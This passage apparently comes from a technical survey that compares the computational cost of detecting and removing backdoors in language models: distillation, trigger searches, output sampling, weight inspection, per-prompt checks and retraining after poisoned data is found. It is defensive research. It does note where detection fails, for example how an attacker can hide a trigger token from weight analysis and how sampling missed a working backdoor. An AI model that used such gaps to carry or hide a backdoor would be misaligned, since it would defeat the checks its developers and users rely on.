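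In distillation, a teacher as large as the student adds only a third to the computation for each training token, because the teacher runs only a forward pass. Distilling on 84 million tokens would take about 0.04% of the computation used for the original training. Wang and colleagues rate one distillation-based defence as needing a lot of computation, but this would be true only if the defender needed far more text or had to train the teacher first.

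Even a defender who doesn't know the trigger might need only a short run. Bouger and colleagues planted their backdoors in 50 steps and removed them one at a time, in 20 steps each. Planting decoys and removing one of them on that schedule would take 0.11% of the training computation in the worked example. That figure covers one attempt, and the defender may have to repeat the run if other decoys are needed.

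The survey's claim is more accurate for trigger searches. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, describe a search that avoids trying every combination of tokens. It scores every single token, keeps the best few, tries adding each token in the vocabulary to those, and repeats. The time this takes is roughly

K × (T + N × T × (2 + 3 + … + J)),

where T is the time for one scan of the vocabulary, K is the number of possible answers the model can give, N is the number of candidates kept, and J is the trigger's length. With two possible answers and 20 candidates, a three-token trigger takes 202 scans and a ten-token trigger takes 2,162.

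Li, Yang and colleagues timed several backdoor detection methods on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, using one A100, an older Nvidia GPU. Their full search took 1,400 minutes. A faster version, which detects a backdoor without recovering the trigger, took 20 minutes. DBS, the fastest of the other methods, took 8 minutes, but in a test on larger models it wrongly flagged nine out of ten clean models.

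If the time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the full search would take about three weeks on one A100 for a 13-billion-parameter model. That is around 1% of the machine time training the model takes, so the search would be practical for the developer, but someone with a single GPU might not want to wait that long for each model they download. The method also works only on models that choose from a fixed list of one-token answers.

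Searching for a trigger can be slower in generative models because each test requires the model to write text. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) studies backdoors that make a model write unnecessarily long answers. Finding a three-token trigger takes about 51 scans of the vocabulary. Defending one model takes about 261 scans, because the defender must also run the search on ten models with a known two-token trigger.

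Some searches take much less computation but are less dependable. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that examines a model's parameters without running the model. It identified one of the trigger's tokens for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. An attacker who knows about the method can keep the token from ranking first overall, although traces of it remain in the parameters.

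Sampling text in the hope that the model outputs its poisoned examples also takes very little computation. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have triggered it. *TARE* (2026) reports no success in 300,000 samples from a model whose backdoor worked every time. That experiment looked for the planted responses after short random openings, so it doesn't directly test Microsoft's scanner, which uses the marker for a user's turn. If each sample were 100 tokens long, generating 300,000 with the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 0.004% of the computation used to train it. A defender could easily generate ten times as many samples and still find nothing.

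None of these searches applies to poison without a trigger, as *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) notes.

### Costs that operations don't measure

O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on 198,184 labelled documents. They started with scientific papers that experts had already sorted, then used language models to add more varied examples. Labels don't always have to be detailed. Rathi and Radford found that token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse than those trained on token labels.

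CleanGen needs a clean reference model, and some detectors use clean models to set their thresholds. If a defender has none, training one the same size as the suspect model would take as much computation as retraining the suspect model.

A check on every prompt adds computation and delay each time the model is used, whereas a repair takes the same amount of computation however many people use the model. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) tests for a trigger by adding the user's prompt to a fixed test question and checking whether the model's answers to that question change. Sampling ten answers from an 8-billion-parameter model took 2.78 seconds one after another, or 0.67 seconds as a batch. The check needs only the first ten tokens of each answer, or 100 tokens per prompt. With the 13-billion-parameter model, generating these tokens for 2.5 million prompts would take as many operations as the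 20-step removal run.

The word check in ONION processes the whole prompt once for each word. If every word is one token, checking a 100-word prompt with the smallest GPT-2 takes nearly as many operations as processing it once with the 13-billion-parameter model. For a 1,000-word prompt, the check takes about nine times as many operations as the larger model. A check that needs little computation for short questions can therefore need a lot for contracts or long reports.

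Filtering the data takes little computation before training, but if the poisoning is discovered after release, the developer has to filter the data and train again. Restarting from a saved intermediate version may not save much computation, because if 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random, the first will usually appear within the first 1% of training. The developer could restart from a later point if the model can train on some of them without learning the backdoor. If it can tolerate 100, as in the gibberish experiments, the developer could restart about 40% of the way through and repeat the other 60%. Copies already downloaded would still contain the backdoor.

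### What each defender can afford

For a large model, running a small classifier over the whole corpus and a larger one on the documents it flags takes little computation compared with training. So do short repairs and even a long trigger search. Retraining takes much more. O'Brien and colleagues did their pre-training runs, for models of only 6.9 billion parameters, under a computing contract worth $476,000.

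A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model can't clean the original corpus, but it can examine its own data much more thoroughly than the developer could examine that corpus. Its dataset is small enough to check with a large judge model, which would take too much computation on a web corpus. Reading 100,000 examples of 500 tokens each with a 70-billion-parameter judge takes about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly the same as the 20-step removal run on the 13-billion-parameter model.

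Someone who downloads a model and has one GPU can sample its output, examine its parameters or, if the model fits in memory, try a small repair such as CROW. Renting several GPUs for a few hours would make the 20-step run possible too, but retraining the model or training a clean reference model would still take too much computation. Not knowing the trigger is often a bigger obstacle than computation.

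A company that offers a model as an online service can check every prompt if its users will tolerate the delay. These checks suit a model with few users, or temporary use while the company investigates a suspected backdoor. For a heavily used model, a repair soon takes less total computation than checking every prompt.
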